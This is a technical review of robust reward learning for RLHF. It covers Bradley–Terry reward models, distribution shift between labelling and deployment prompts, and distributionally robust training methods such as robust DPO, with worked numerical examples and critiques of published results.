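# Distribution-shift sets and latent overlap in robust reward learning

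## How reward models are trained on comparisons, and how deployment prompts differ

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that scores how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person or another AI system sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. They then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Robust reward learning addresses a weakness in RLHF, which is that the comparisons come from one collection of prompts but developers rely on the scores for another. Researchers therefore have to determine which changes in the prompts a reward model should withstand, and whether the comparisons contain any information about the new prompts.

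Annotators compare answers because comparing is easier than writing. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that tone, politeness or harmlessness rarely reduce to one correct response that an annotator could write, and that good written responses are slow and expensive to collect. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two responses and the user's choice make one comparison.

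### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every response y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y), and makes the chance that people prefer response A to response B depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

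Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the function r that makes the observed choices most probable, which means minimising, over n comparisons, the loss

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ).

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 units above the rejected one, that comparison adds 0.13 to the summed loss. If it scores the rejected answer 2 units higher instead, the comparison adds 2.13. In practice, as Liu and colleagues describe, engineers replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with a part that returns a single number. If the rest of the network is frozen, the score is a weighted sum of the features the network computes from the prompt and answer, and the loss is that of logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

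Because one score is subtracted from the other, adding 5 to the scores of both answers about the South African president leaves the gap, the predicted preference and the loss unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no Bradley–Terry probability, even if the constant differs between prompts. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt. They don't show whether a good answer to a coding question deserves a higher score than a good answer to a health question. In the weighted-sum version, any feature that describes only the prompt has the same value for both responses and cancels.

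In a sports league with a fixed list of players, the results determine every player's strength up to one shared constant, provided that chains of wins link each player to every other. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites this classical result and concludes that items can be meaningfully compared only if similar training comparisons connect them. RLHF annotators do not normally compare answers to different prompts, so each prompt is like a separate league with its own free constant. The reward model still scores all answers on one scale, but the levels it sets for different prompts come from its architecture and earlier training because the labels do not determine them. Most of the prompt-response pairs it has to score also never appeared in a training comparison, so it scores them by the features they share with the training data. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward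 Modeling* (2024), statisticians were already predicting strength from features in 1973, though on a smaller scale.

The free constant does little harm in policy training, because the policy only has to choose among responses to a given prompt. It is a problem for absolute measures of a reward model's error, such as the one in the bound below.

### Prompt, response and preference shift

Collecting a comparison takes three steps. First, a prompt is sampled from the labelling distribution, P_lab. Next, a policy, π_ref, generates two responses to it. This policy is often a language model trained to imitate written demonstrations. Finally, a person chooses between the two responses. Each step can change between labelling and deployment while the other two stay the same.

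Prompt shift is a change in the distribution of prompts between reward model training and deployment. For example, a developer might collect comparisons mainly on programming questions, then release a product that attracts people who ask about their medication. The deployment distribution, P_dep, would then give health questions more weight than the training distribution, P_lab.

Training the policy causes response shift. The reward model learns from the starting policy's responses, and every update moves the policy further from where it started. For example, annotators may have compared two-paragraph answers, while the policy now writes two-page ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that more comparisons of the starting policy's responses may not help. If the reward model cannot represent people's true reward exactly, its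 best fit on the old responses generally differs from its best fit on the new ones, and even unlimited old data only brings it closer to the best fit on the old responses.

In preference shift, the prompt and both responses stay the same, but the preferred response changes. The South African question is an example, since an informed annotator would have picked "Jacob Zuma" until February 2018. Tastes change as well as facts, and *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) tests training methods on simulated preferences whose underlying weights change over 100 time steps. Selecting better prompts doesn't fix this problem, because the labels on those prompts can still be outdated.

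Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) gave an early statement of the problem in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They wanted a reward model that stays accurate on states the agent has never visited, so that it would encourage untried good behaviour and discourage untried bad behaviour. They thought the shift more serious for the reward model than for the policy, since developers can sometimes repair a policy by further training if the reward model is still intact. They knew of no principled solution, but suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and passing them to a person, or widening the training distribution until it covers all relevant cases. They also recommended collecting feedback while the policy trains, so that the reward model keeps up with the states the policy visits.

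Measuring how each shift affects accuracy requires an experiment that holds the other steps fixed. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project and a set of English texts, which served as prompts, with competing summaries. They translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. With everything in English, the model picked the preferred summary 72.3% of the time. Translating only the texts lowered this to 70.3%, translating only the summaries to 65.7%, and translating both to 64.4%.

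The effect of prompt shift looks mild in these figures, but the experiment is weak evidence that it is mild in general. In a second test, LeVine and colleagues replaced, deleted and inserted words at random, and even with completely random prompts accuracy fell less than they had expected. The model may have scored the summaries largely without using the text they summarised. That would make it insensitive to prompt shift in this test, but of little use where the quality of an answer depends on the details of the question. The reward model was also small and is now old.

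Training on one preference dataset and evaluating on another is closer to practice but harder to interpret. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large reward models on labels from smaller ones and tested them on unseen datasets. One large model, trained on HelpSteer3, beat its small teacher by 0.33 points of accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons and by 4.69 points on UltraFeedback, but was 2.61 points less accurate than the teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Prompts, response styles and annotation rules all differ between these datasets, so nobody can attribute the lower accuracy to one kind of shift.

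### Four distances between prompt distributions

Anyone who wants a reward model to withstand "nearby" prompt distributions has to say what nearby means. A small example makes the options concrete. Suppose that all prompts fall into three categories:

| Category | Share at labelling (P_lab) | Share in deployment (P_dep) | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Writing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
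| Health | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |

The density ratio, w(x) = P_dep(x) / P_lab(x), is how many times as likely an input is in deployment as in the labelled data. In this example, the ratio for a health prompt is 3. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with non-zero probability, and the two distributions here have the same support.

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, collect the standard definitions of distance. Total variation is the largest disagreement between the two distributions about the probability of any set of prompts:

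TV = ½ Σ |P_dep(x) − P_lab(x)| = ½ (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2.

It runs from 0 to 1. It is also the smallest share of prompts that would have to change category to turn one distribution into the other, here one prompt in five.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over deployment prompts:

KL = Σ P_dep(x) log( P_dep(x) / P_lab(x) ) = 0.4 log 0.67 + 0.3 log 1 + 0.3 log 3 = 0.167 nats,

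a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. KL has no upper limit and depends on the order of the two distributions: the divergence of labelling from deployment is 0.133. It also caps total variation, by a result called Pinsker's inequality that *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses to relate the distances. Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which in the example gives a ceiling of 0.29 for a true value of 0.2.

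The chi-squared distance squares each difference and divides it by the labelling share:

χ² = Σ (P_dep(x) − P_lab(x))² / P_lab(x) = 0.04/0.6 + 0 + 0.04/0.1 = 0.467.

Coding and health both moved by 0.2, but health contributes 0.4 to the total of 0.467 and coding only 0.067, because health was rare at labelling. Gibbs and Su warn that the order of the arguments varies between authors. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) puts a factor of one half in front, which would reduce the total to 0.233. A radius ε, the largest distance that a method allows for, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula it refers to.

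Wasserstein distance works differently. Think of probability as earth, and of the distance as the least work needed to shovel one heap into the shape of the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it travels:

W = minimum of E[ d(X, X′) ], over all ways of pairing a labelling prompt X with a deployment prompt X′.

The Wasserstein distance W requires a distance d between individual prompts. In the example, a probability of 0.2 has to move from coding to health, so W = 0.2 × d(coding, health). If every category lies at distance 1 from every other, W is 0.2, the same as total variation, because total variation is the Wasserstein distance in which any two different prompts are 1 apart. If someone instead judges coding and health questions to be only 0.5 apart, W falls to 0.1. Total variation, KL and chi-squared depend only on the density ratio, so their values are the same whether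 or not a new category resembles the old ones.

### How far the error can grow

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a bound that relates the chi-squared distance to reward-model error. Let r(x, y) be the true reward and r̂(x, y) the learned one, both between 0 and 1, and let e = r̂ − r be the error. The labelled data follow D_lab = P_lab(x) π_ref(y|x), and deployment follows D_dep = P_dep(x) π(y|x), where π is the trained policy. The quantity of interest is E_dep[e], the average amount by which the reward model overrates or underrates the policy.

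The argument first moves this average back to the labelled data. Writing w now for the density ratio of whole prompt–response pairs, D_dep / D_lab,

E_dep[e] = E_lab[w e].

Each labelled pair counts in proportion to how much more often it turns up in deployment. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the ratio from the error:

|E_lab[w e]| ≤ √E_lab[w²] × √E_lab[e²].

Because w averages exactly 1 over the labelled data, E_lab[w²] equals 1 + χ², with the chi-squared distance taken between D_dep and D_lab. The result is

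|E_dep[e]| ≤ C × √E_lab[e²], with C = √(1 + χ²).

The absolute average error in deployment is at most C times the root-mean-square error on the labelled distribution, where C is the coverage coefficient. If the deployment distribution matches the labelled distribution exactly, C is 1.

The density ratio of a pair is the ratio for the prompt times the ratio for the response given the prompt. Tang and colleagues use this to split the coefficient. They replace the response part by its worst value over all prompts in the support of P_lab, and obtain C ≤ C_prompt × C_policy, where

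C_prompt = √E[ (P_dep(x) / P_lab(x))² ], averaged over labelling prompts,

C_policy = the largest value, over prompts x, of √E[ (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))² ], averaged over responses from π_ref.

The three categories give C_prompt² = 0.6 × 0.67² + 0.3 × 1² + 0.1 × 3² = 1.467, so C_prompt = 1.21. If the policy still writes the responses it wrote at labelling time, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the training prompts can produce an average error of at most 0.121 on the deployment prompts. The average error reaches this limit when the errors are all in the same direction and proportional to the density ratios, which makes them about 0.055 on coding, 0.083 on writing and 0.248 on health.

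The policy factor can easily be the larger one. Suppose that for every prompt, π_ref writes a short answer 90% of the time and a long one 10% of the time, while the trained policy writes a short answer 30% of the time and a long one 70% of the time, with nothing else changed. Then C_policy² = 0.3²/0.9 + 0.7²/0.1 = 5, so the policy factor is 2.24 and the combined coefficient is 2.71. The change in answer length contributes far more to the combined coefficient than tripling the share of health prompts does.

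The bound applies to the average error, in which errors of opposite sign cancel. A reward model that scores every coding answer 0.3 too high and every health answer 0.4 too low, and is exact on writing, has an average deployment error of zero (0.4 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.4), though it is wrong on seven prompts in ten. Bounding the root-mean-square error in deployment requires a larger multiplier. The square root of the largest density ratio is enough, which is √3 ≈ 1.73 in the example.

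Tang and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise labels do not normally reveal the other factor, E_lab[e²], because the Bradley–Terry model leaves a constant free. A reward model could reproduce every difference between responses and still add 0.2 to every health answer. No comparison would expose this error of 0.2 on all health prompts. Since developers cannot determine E_lab[e²] from the comparison data, the coefficient C that multiplies it is useful mainly for estimating how much worse the error may get under one deployment than under another.

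### A category with no labelled examples

If 1% of deployment prompts are legal questions and the comparisons contain none, the labelling shares stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with 0 for legal, and the deployment shares become 0.39, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.01. Total variation rises only from 0.2 to 0.21, and Wasserstein distance stays finite. But the density ratio for legal prompts is 0.01 divided by 0, so KL, chi-squared and the prompt factor all become infinite.

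Suppose legal prompts make up a small share s of the labelled prompts. They contribute 0.01²/s to C_prompt², which grows as s shrinks. The contribution is 0.1 when one labelled prompt in a thousand is legal, 1 when one in ten thousand is, and 100 when one in a million is. At s = 0 the derivation fails at its first step, because no reweighting of the labelled data can account for prompts the data do not contain. Tang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that P_dep gives no probability to prompts outside the support of P_lab, and that the policy gives none to responses outside the support of π_ref.

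The average error stays finite even when the bound is infinite. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a reward model that is wrong on every legal prompt adds at most 0.01 to the average error. Applying the same inequality to only the three labelled categories gives a bound of 1.21 times the root-mean-square error, plus that 0.01. The legal prompts have little effect on the overall average, but the error matters a lot to the person with the legal question, because the comparisons put no limit on how wrong the score may be.

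Whether a category is missing depends on how the categories are defined. Few real prompts recur word for word, so a developer who compares raw texts will find almost no overlap between labelling and deployment. Sorting the same prompts into three bins may show complete overlap and give a reassuring 1.21. Research on robust reward learning offers four responses to this problem. Mandal and colleagues train against the worst distribution within a fixed distance of the labelling distribution, so they don't have to predict which change will occur. Others would build the shift set from named groups of prompts and recorded changes in use, arguing that a fixed distance admits many changes that never happen and leaves out some that do. A third view gives latent overlap priority over the choice of set. Every combination of the features that determine the reward, such as topic and truthfulness, must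 occur somewhere in the comparisons, or the labels don't determine how to score it. The most practical approach is to measure how well the comparisons cover deployment and spend the labelling budget on new comparisons where coverage is poor.

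## The case for guarding against every distribution within a fixed distance

Developers collect comparisons before they know who will use the product, so they cannot sample the deployment prompts at that point. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the forecast with a limit on how far the prompts can move. The developer chooses a radius ε and trains the reward model r to minimise the largest expected loss over every distribution P within that radius:

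minimise over r: the maximum of E_P[ loss(r) ] over all P with distance(P, P_lab) ≤ ε.

If the deployment distribution lies inside the set, its expected loss cannot exceed this maximum, whichever distribution it turns out to be.

If a reward model's average loss on the three categories is 0.3 for coding, 0.5 for writing and 0.9 for health, the labelling shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an overall average of 0.42. Under total variation, the worst distribution moves a share ε of the prompts from the category with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. At ε = 0.2 the shares become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the loss is 0.54. At ε = 0.4 they become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the loss is 0.66. The worst distribution at ε = 0.2 happens to be the example's deployment distribution, so a developer who trained against it would have prepared for the growth in health questions without predicting it.

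Suppose a second reward model has losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Its average loss on the labelling prompts is 0.45, so ordinary training selects the first model. Its worst-case loss at ε = 0.2 is 0.49, so robust training selects the second. Choosing the second model raises the average loss on the labelling prompts by 0.03, but lowers the loss by 0.05 if the prompts shift in the worst direction.

This approach doesn't require deployment data or sorting the prompts into groups. It also fits existing training code, because only the weights on the comparisons change. Other methods guard against a set of possible reward functions instead of a set of distributions, but Mandal and colleagues object that nobody knows how to choose that set. Guarding against distributions within a fixed distance still requires choosing the radius, but that is a single number.

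### Reweighting each batch

The algorithm that Mandal and colleagues propose for reward models repeats five steps:

1. Draw a random batch of n comparisons.
2. Compute the Bradley–Terry loss of each one under the current reward model.
3. Find the weights that make the weighted loss of the batch as large as possible, while staying within distance ε of equal weights.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with those weights.
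5. Update the reward model with that gradient, and return to step 1.

Under total variation, the solution to step 3 moves a total weight of ε from the easiest comparisons (those with the lowest losses) to the hardest. In a batch of 16, each comparison starts with a weight of 0.0625. At ε = 0.2, the three easiest comparisons lose all their weight, the fourth loses a fifth, and the hardest rises to 0.2625, which is 4.2 times its normal weight. Once ε reaches 0.94, the hardest comparison has all the weight and the other fifteen have no effect on the update. Mandal and colleagues list a batch size of 16 per processor, so if their code computes the weights within each such batch, these weights produced their results.

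Their convergence theorem assumes that the true reward is linear, meaning it equals φ(x, y)·ω for a known feature vector φ(x, y) with norm at most 1 and some weight vector ω with norm at most F. This makes the loss convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and it justifies returning the average of the parameters over all T steps. They prove that the robust loss of this average is within a tolerance δ of the best possible, up to a constant factor, if T is of order 1/δ² and n / log n is at least of order F²(1 + 2ε)²/δ². For neural reward models, whose loss is not convex, they claim only convergence to a point where the gradient is zero, and in practice they keep the best model found during training.

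The batch-size condition depends on a lemma with a mistake in its proof. A batch usually understates the worst-case loss, because it may not contain the hardest comparisons. According to the lemma, the average shortfall shrinks like √(log n / n). The proof bounds the root-mean-square of the density ratio by its mean, but the root-mean-square is never smaller than the mean. Suppose that one comparison in a million has a loss of 1 and all others have a loss of 0. At ε = 0.2, the worst distribution gives that comparison a probability of 0.2, so the worst-case loss is 0.2. A batch of 100,000 omits the comparison about 90% of the time, and the average worst-case loss over batches of this size is about 0.02. The average shortfall is therefore about 0.18, while the lemma's bound is 0.052.

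Chi-squared sets do not have this problem, because the chi-squared distance directly limits the root-mean-square ratio. For total variation, the algorithm still minimises the average worst case over batches of the size used, if the loss is convex. This average can be far from the worst case over the whole distribution when hard inputs are rare, and handling rare inputs is a major reason for wanting robustness.

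### What the Gemma-2B results show

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on 400,000 comparisons from the public Unified-Feedback collection. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Its four categories are ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy over these categories, first as the mean of five training runs with its standard error, and then for the single run they report in more detail.

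| Radius ε | Mean of five runs (%) | Single run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 71.7 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 73.3 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 74.6 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 ± 4.6 | 71.8 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 ± 5.3 | 73.3 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 73.4 |

The best radius improves the average by 0.6 points, which is about the standard error of the difference. Two of the paper's other experiments each included a standard reward model trained on the same filtered version of the data. Those two models scored 73.6% and 73.0% on RewardBench, so repeating standard training can change the result by as much as the robust method did.

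The average also hides a gain in one category and a loss in another. At ε = 0.2, accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, with standard errors of 1.8 and 1.6. Accuracy on difficult chat fell from 45.0% to 42.5%, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.6, which makes the loss statistically clearer than the gain. Most of the reasoning gain in the single run came from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 61.7% at ε = 0.2 and to 71.1% at ε = 0.4. None of the six programming sets in that run ever gained more than 5.5 points. Mandal and colleagues say they don't know why robustness should help with reasoning in particular.

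The instability between runs matters more than the small gain. Someone who saw only the single run would choose ε = 0.4, which scored 74.6% in that run. Over five runs, the same radius averages 61.0%, eleven points below standard training. At ε = 1.0, the standard error over five runs is 8.7 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 19 points, so some of those models must have scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. With the larger Mistral-7B, no radius beat standard training, which scored 79.3%, compared with 78.8% at ε = 0.2 and 69.1% at ε = 0.4.

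None of this tests the guarantee, because Mandal and colleagues did not measure the distance between RewardBench and Unified-Feedback. Few texts occur in both, so the total variation distance between the raw texts is probably close to 1. A ball of radius 0.2 would then not contain RewardBench, and the guarantee would not apply to accuracy on it.

Mandal and colleagues also applied the idea to policy training. Their robust version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, gives more weight to prompts on which the current policy earns a low reward. They made a robust version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) too, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) as the reward, where β is a constant, and minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss. They tested policies on RewardBench by checking whether each policy gave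 the better response a higher probability than the worse one.

The best radius ε varied with the method and the test set. It was 0.2 for reward models. For PPO it was 0.1, which raised the RewardBench average from 48.7% to 52.3%, and for DPO it was 1.0, which raised the average from 50.3% to 57.0%, each in a single run. On two other test sets, the best radius for DPO was 0.8 and 0.4. Mandal and colleagues found these values by comparing evaluation results. Developers who cannot foresee the deployment prompts have no such results to compare, so they need another rule for choosing ε.

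The DPO results also make the cause of the gains less certain. On held-out comparisons from the training collection, accuracy rose from 60.9% with standard DPO to 64.5% at ε = 1.0. Robust training should lose a little accuracy on the original distribution in exchange for protection against shifts. An improvement without any shift suggests that concentrating on hard comparisons made training more effective, perhaps because standard DPO had underfit the data.

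### Wasserstein and KL versions of DPO

Total variation is only one way to define the set. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) develops DPO variants that use the Wasserstein and KL distances. Their sets surround the joint distribution of the prompt, both responses and the label, so they cover shifts in prompts, responses and preferences together.

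The KL version, KLDPO, gives comparison i a weight proportional to exp( loss_i / τ ), where τ is a constant. This spreads the extra weight more evenly than total variation does. With τ = 0.5, the shares of the three categories change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.43, 0.32 and 0.24, and the loss rises from 0.42 to 0.51. The developer sets τ rather than the radius. A smaller τ corresponds to a larger ball, but the radius for a fixed τ differs from batch to batch, depending on how much the losses vary. Xu and colleagues used τ = 0.005 in some experiments. In their formula, this gives a comparison about 22,000 times the weight of one whose loss is 0.05 lower, so almost all the weight can go to one comparison.

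The Wasserstein version, WDPO, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss + ε × √( average of ‖∇_z loss‖² ),

where z stands for the whole comparison and the gradient measures how quickly the loss changes when z changes slightly. The penalty discourages a policy whose loss would jump if the prompt or a response were a little different. It approximates the Wasserstein worst case when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. The approximation therefore applies to small changes around the collected data, not to a large fixed radius.

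Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust policy's parameters falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. At these rates, halving the error takes sixteen times as many comparisons, rather than four times as many. The proof assumes that the differences between the two responses' features vary in every direction under every distribution in the set. This excludes the case where the comparisons provide no information about some feature.

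Their experiments mostly change the preferences rather than the prompts. In one, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on simulated preferences that mainly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually moved the test reward towards anger. Standard DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the reward moved, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable and beat it under the shift. In another, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of qualities scored by the reward model ArmoRM, such as truthfulness and complexity. They tested it on five scores, three of which they had not used in training, and both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

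The largest gains come from a third experiment, which trained on ArmoRM's overall score and tested general ability. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, KLDPO with τ = 0.01 raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 with DPO to 0.75, and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22. The multi-step reasoning score fell from 0.44 to 0.36. The comparison includes neither error bars nor the model's scores before preference training. A mathematics score of 0.03 is low enough that DPO may have damaged an ability that KLDPO left intact. If so, the gain would be weak evidence of robustness to shifts in the data.

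Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, keep the sets but replace the training method. Their DRO-REBEL builds on REBEL, which repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy and obtains a reward for each. REBEL then adjusts the policy so that the change in the two responses' relative log-probability matches the difference in reward. Its loss is the squared mismatch, and DRO-REBEL minimises the worst case of that loss over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ball. Because each round uses fresh responses, the ball moves with the policy, which addresses response shift more directly than a fixed set of comparisons can.

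Sahu and Wells also criticise the proofs by Xu and colleagues. Those proofs show that the loss on a sample is close to the true loss for any fixed policy, but then apply this result to a policy chosen using that same sample. That step needs a guarantee that holds for all policies at once, which Sahu and Wells supply. For the KL and Wasserstein sets, they prove that the parameter error falls at the rate n^(−1/2), as in ordinary training, if the features vary enough in every round and some further technical conditions hold. They conjecture the same rate for chi-squared sets.

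In a repetition of the fear-and-anger experiment, the chi-squared version of DRO-REBEL was the most stable method. WDPO and KLDPO improved only modestly on DPO, less than Xu and colleagues had reported for the same task. On the ArmoRM task, the DRO-REBEL variants did better than their DPO counterparts on the qualities absent from training.

DRO-REBEL takes the rewards as given, which limits its use against reward-model error. Its theory allows noise in the reward differences only if the noise averages zero for any given prompt and pair of responses. A reward model that scores confident health answers above correct ones makes the same error every time, and resampling responses from a better policy does not remove it.

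### Prompts that no comparison covers

The algorithm of Mandal and colleagues can only reweight comparisons already in the data. If the data contain no legal questions, no choice of weights adds one, whether ε is 0.2 or 1. A total variation ball, as defined mathematically, also includes distributions with prompts that are missing from the data. For example, a ball of radius 0.21 includes the earlier deployment distribution with 1% legal prompts. The training procedure leaves out that part of the ball, but a developer who reads the guarantee literally would believe it covers legal questions.

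A defender can reply that such a rare category hardly changes the average loss if the loss is bounded, but that does not help the people who ask about that category.

Wasserstein sets are a better answer because they allow probability to move to new inputs. A comparison about a medical consent form could move a short distance to become one about a tenancy agreement. But text has no gradient until someone represents it as numbers, so "a short distance" depends on the representation, and WDPO's penalty covers only the immediate surroundings of each collected comparison. The moved comparison can also keep its old label, so if people want a cautious answer about consent forms and a direct one about tenancy agreements, the method trains the model to be robust around the wrong preference. Wasserstein training can therefore help with new prompts that resemble old ones and call for the same kind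 of answer, but does little for other prompts.

### Mislabelled comparisons

In the three-category example, the worst case moves weight between categories, but in the actual algorithm it moves weight between individual comparisons, each with its label attached. A comparison can have a high loss because it belongs to a neglected category or because the annotator clicked on the wrong answer, and the algorithm weights it the same way in either case.

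Suppose a batch of 16 comparisons all depend on one feature, such as whether the answer names its source. Fifteen labels favour the sourced answer, and one is a mistake. Ordinary training settles on a reward gap of 2.7, which predicts that people prefer the sourced answer 94% of the time. Robust training with ε = 0.2 raises the weight of the mistaken comparison, which has the highest loss, from 0.0625 to 0.2625. It then settles on a gap of 1.03, which predicts 74%. If ε is 0.44 or more, the mistake gets at least half the weight and the gap falls to zero, so the reward model learns no preference for the sourced answer despite the fifteen correct labels.

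More generally, if a share m of the labels go against the majority, robust training under total variation ignores such a feature once ε reaches ½ − m. If a quarter of the labels are in the minority, this happens at ε = 0.25. Honest disagreement between annotators has the same effect as error. This threshold could help explain why the Gemma-2B reward models do well at ε = 0.2 and collapse at 0.4. Mandal and colleagues attribute the decline to the very large class of shifts within the larger radius, and did not test the effect of noisy labels.

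The natural remedy is to let the weights depend only on the prompt. If the worst-case distribution can raise the share of health prompts but must keep the mixture of labels within them, one mistaken label counts for no more than before. Robust PPO already does roughly this, since it reweights prompts and uses no human labels. For reward models, the developer would need several comparisons per prompt, or a way to group similar prompts and average their losses. This change is practical, but the developer could no longer claim that the method needs no groups.

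### When robust training chooses the same model

Hu, Niu, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) raise a more basic difficulty in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* They consider the 0–1 loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one). If the set allows individual examples to be reweighted, the worst distribution in it raises the share of wrong answers. Within a total variation distance of ε, a model with error rate e has a worst-case error rate of e + ε, up to a maximum of 1. Adding the same ε to every model's error rate doesn't change their ranking, so the model with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. KL and chi-squared balls give different formulas, but the worst-case error still rises with e.

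Suppose reward model A ranks the responses wrongly on 10% of coding prompts, 10% of writing prompts and 50% of health prompts, while model B does so on 18% of each. With the category shares in the labelling data, A's error rate is 14% and B's is 18%. If the worst-case shift at ε = 0.2 can reweight individual comparisons, the rates rise to 34% and 38%, and A still has the lower rate. If the shift can change only the shares of the three categories, A's rate rises to 22% while B's stays at 18%, so B has the lower rate. Allowing the shift to reweight individual comparisons therefore removes the effect of robustness on the choice of model.

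The result depends on three conditions:

- The loss takes only two values.
- The distance depends only on the density ratio, which excludes Wasserstein.
- The worst-case error stays below 1, because above that point all models tie.

Reward models don't meet the first condition in training, since the Bradley–Terry loss also depends on the size of the gap. Robust training can therefore change the model, and the Gemma-2B results show that it does. But part of that change may be only in confidence. In the batch with one wrong label, robust training at ε = 0.2 lowered the predicted preference for the sourced answer from 94% to 74%, but that answer still came first. A benchmark such as RewardBench counts only which answer comes first, so it would record no difference.

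The strongest reply is that real reward models have limited capacity. If one network cannot fit coding and health equally well, extra weight on health can change which one it fits better, and therefore how it ranks some responses. Experiments have not yet shown how often this happens, because they do not separate this effect from changes in confidence or variation between runs.

### Measuring regret instead of loss

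A high loss may also reflect disagreement among annotators. If they split evenly between two answers to a prompt, no reward model can achieve an expected loss below 0.693 on it. A worst-case objective based on loss keeps moving weight towards such prompts, although further training on them cannot help.

Regret is the difference between a model's loss under a distribution and the lowest loss any available model could achieve under it. Suppose a model's loss is 0.69 on health and 0.3 on coding, and the lowest possible losses are 0.68 and 0.1. Its regret is then 0.01 on health and 0.2 on coding. Minimising the worst-case loss puts the extra weight on health, while minimising the worst-case regret puts it on coding, where the model has more room to improve. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes minimising worst-case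 regret and shows that a small worst-case loss does not guarantee a small regret under every distribution in the set.

Their sets consist of reweighted versions of the training data, so they still contain no new prompts. Combining regret with a Wasserstein ball allows new prompts. The ball contains every distribution reachable by moving the collected data an average distance of at most ε, including distributions over prompts that nobody has labelled. If only prompts move, the ball represents prompt shift alone. If whole comparisons move, it also includes altered responses and, where the distance allows it, reversed labels. Regret reduces the influence of prompts on which people disagree, but training requires more computation because the best achievable loss must be estimated for each candidate distribution. For a distribution over unlabelled prompts, that estimate has to rely on an assumption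 about how preferences carry over from labelled prompts.

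## The case for sets built from named prompt groups and recorded changes in use

A total variation ball of radius 0.2 contains every way of moving a fifth of the prompts. In the three-category example, it includes the growth in health questions, but also deployments the developer may have no reason to expect, such as one in which nobody asks about health or one in which writing falls from 30% of prompts to 10%. Critics of fixed-distance sets therefore hold that a set is credible only if someone can say which properties of the prompts vary in it and by how much. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that a ball around the training distribution can make models overly pessimistic by training them for implausible worst cases.

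Preparing for the wrong shift can also increase loss. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) notes that robust training doesn't guarantee better results when the shift that occurs is not the worst one. Of the two reward models compared earlier, robust training at ε = 0.2 selects the even one, which has losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on coding, writing and health, over the uneven one, which has losses of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. If coding then grows to 80% of prompts, with 15% writing and 5% health, the distance from the labelling distribution is again 0.2, but the even model has a loss of 0.425 and the uneven model 0.36.

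### Named groups and subpopulations of a minimum size

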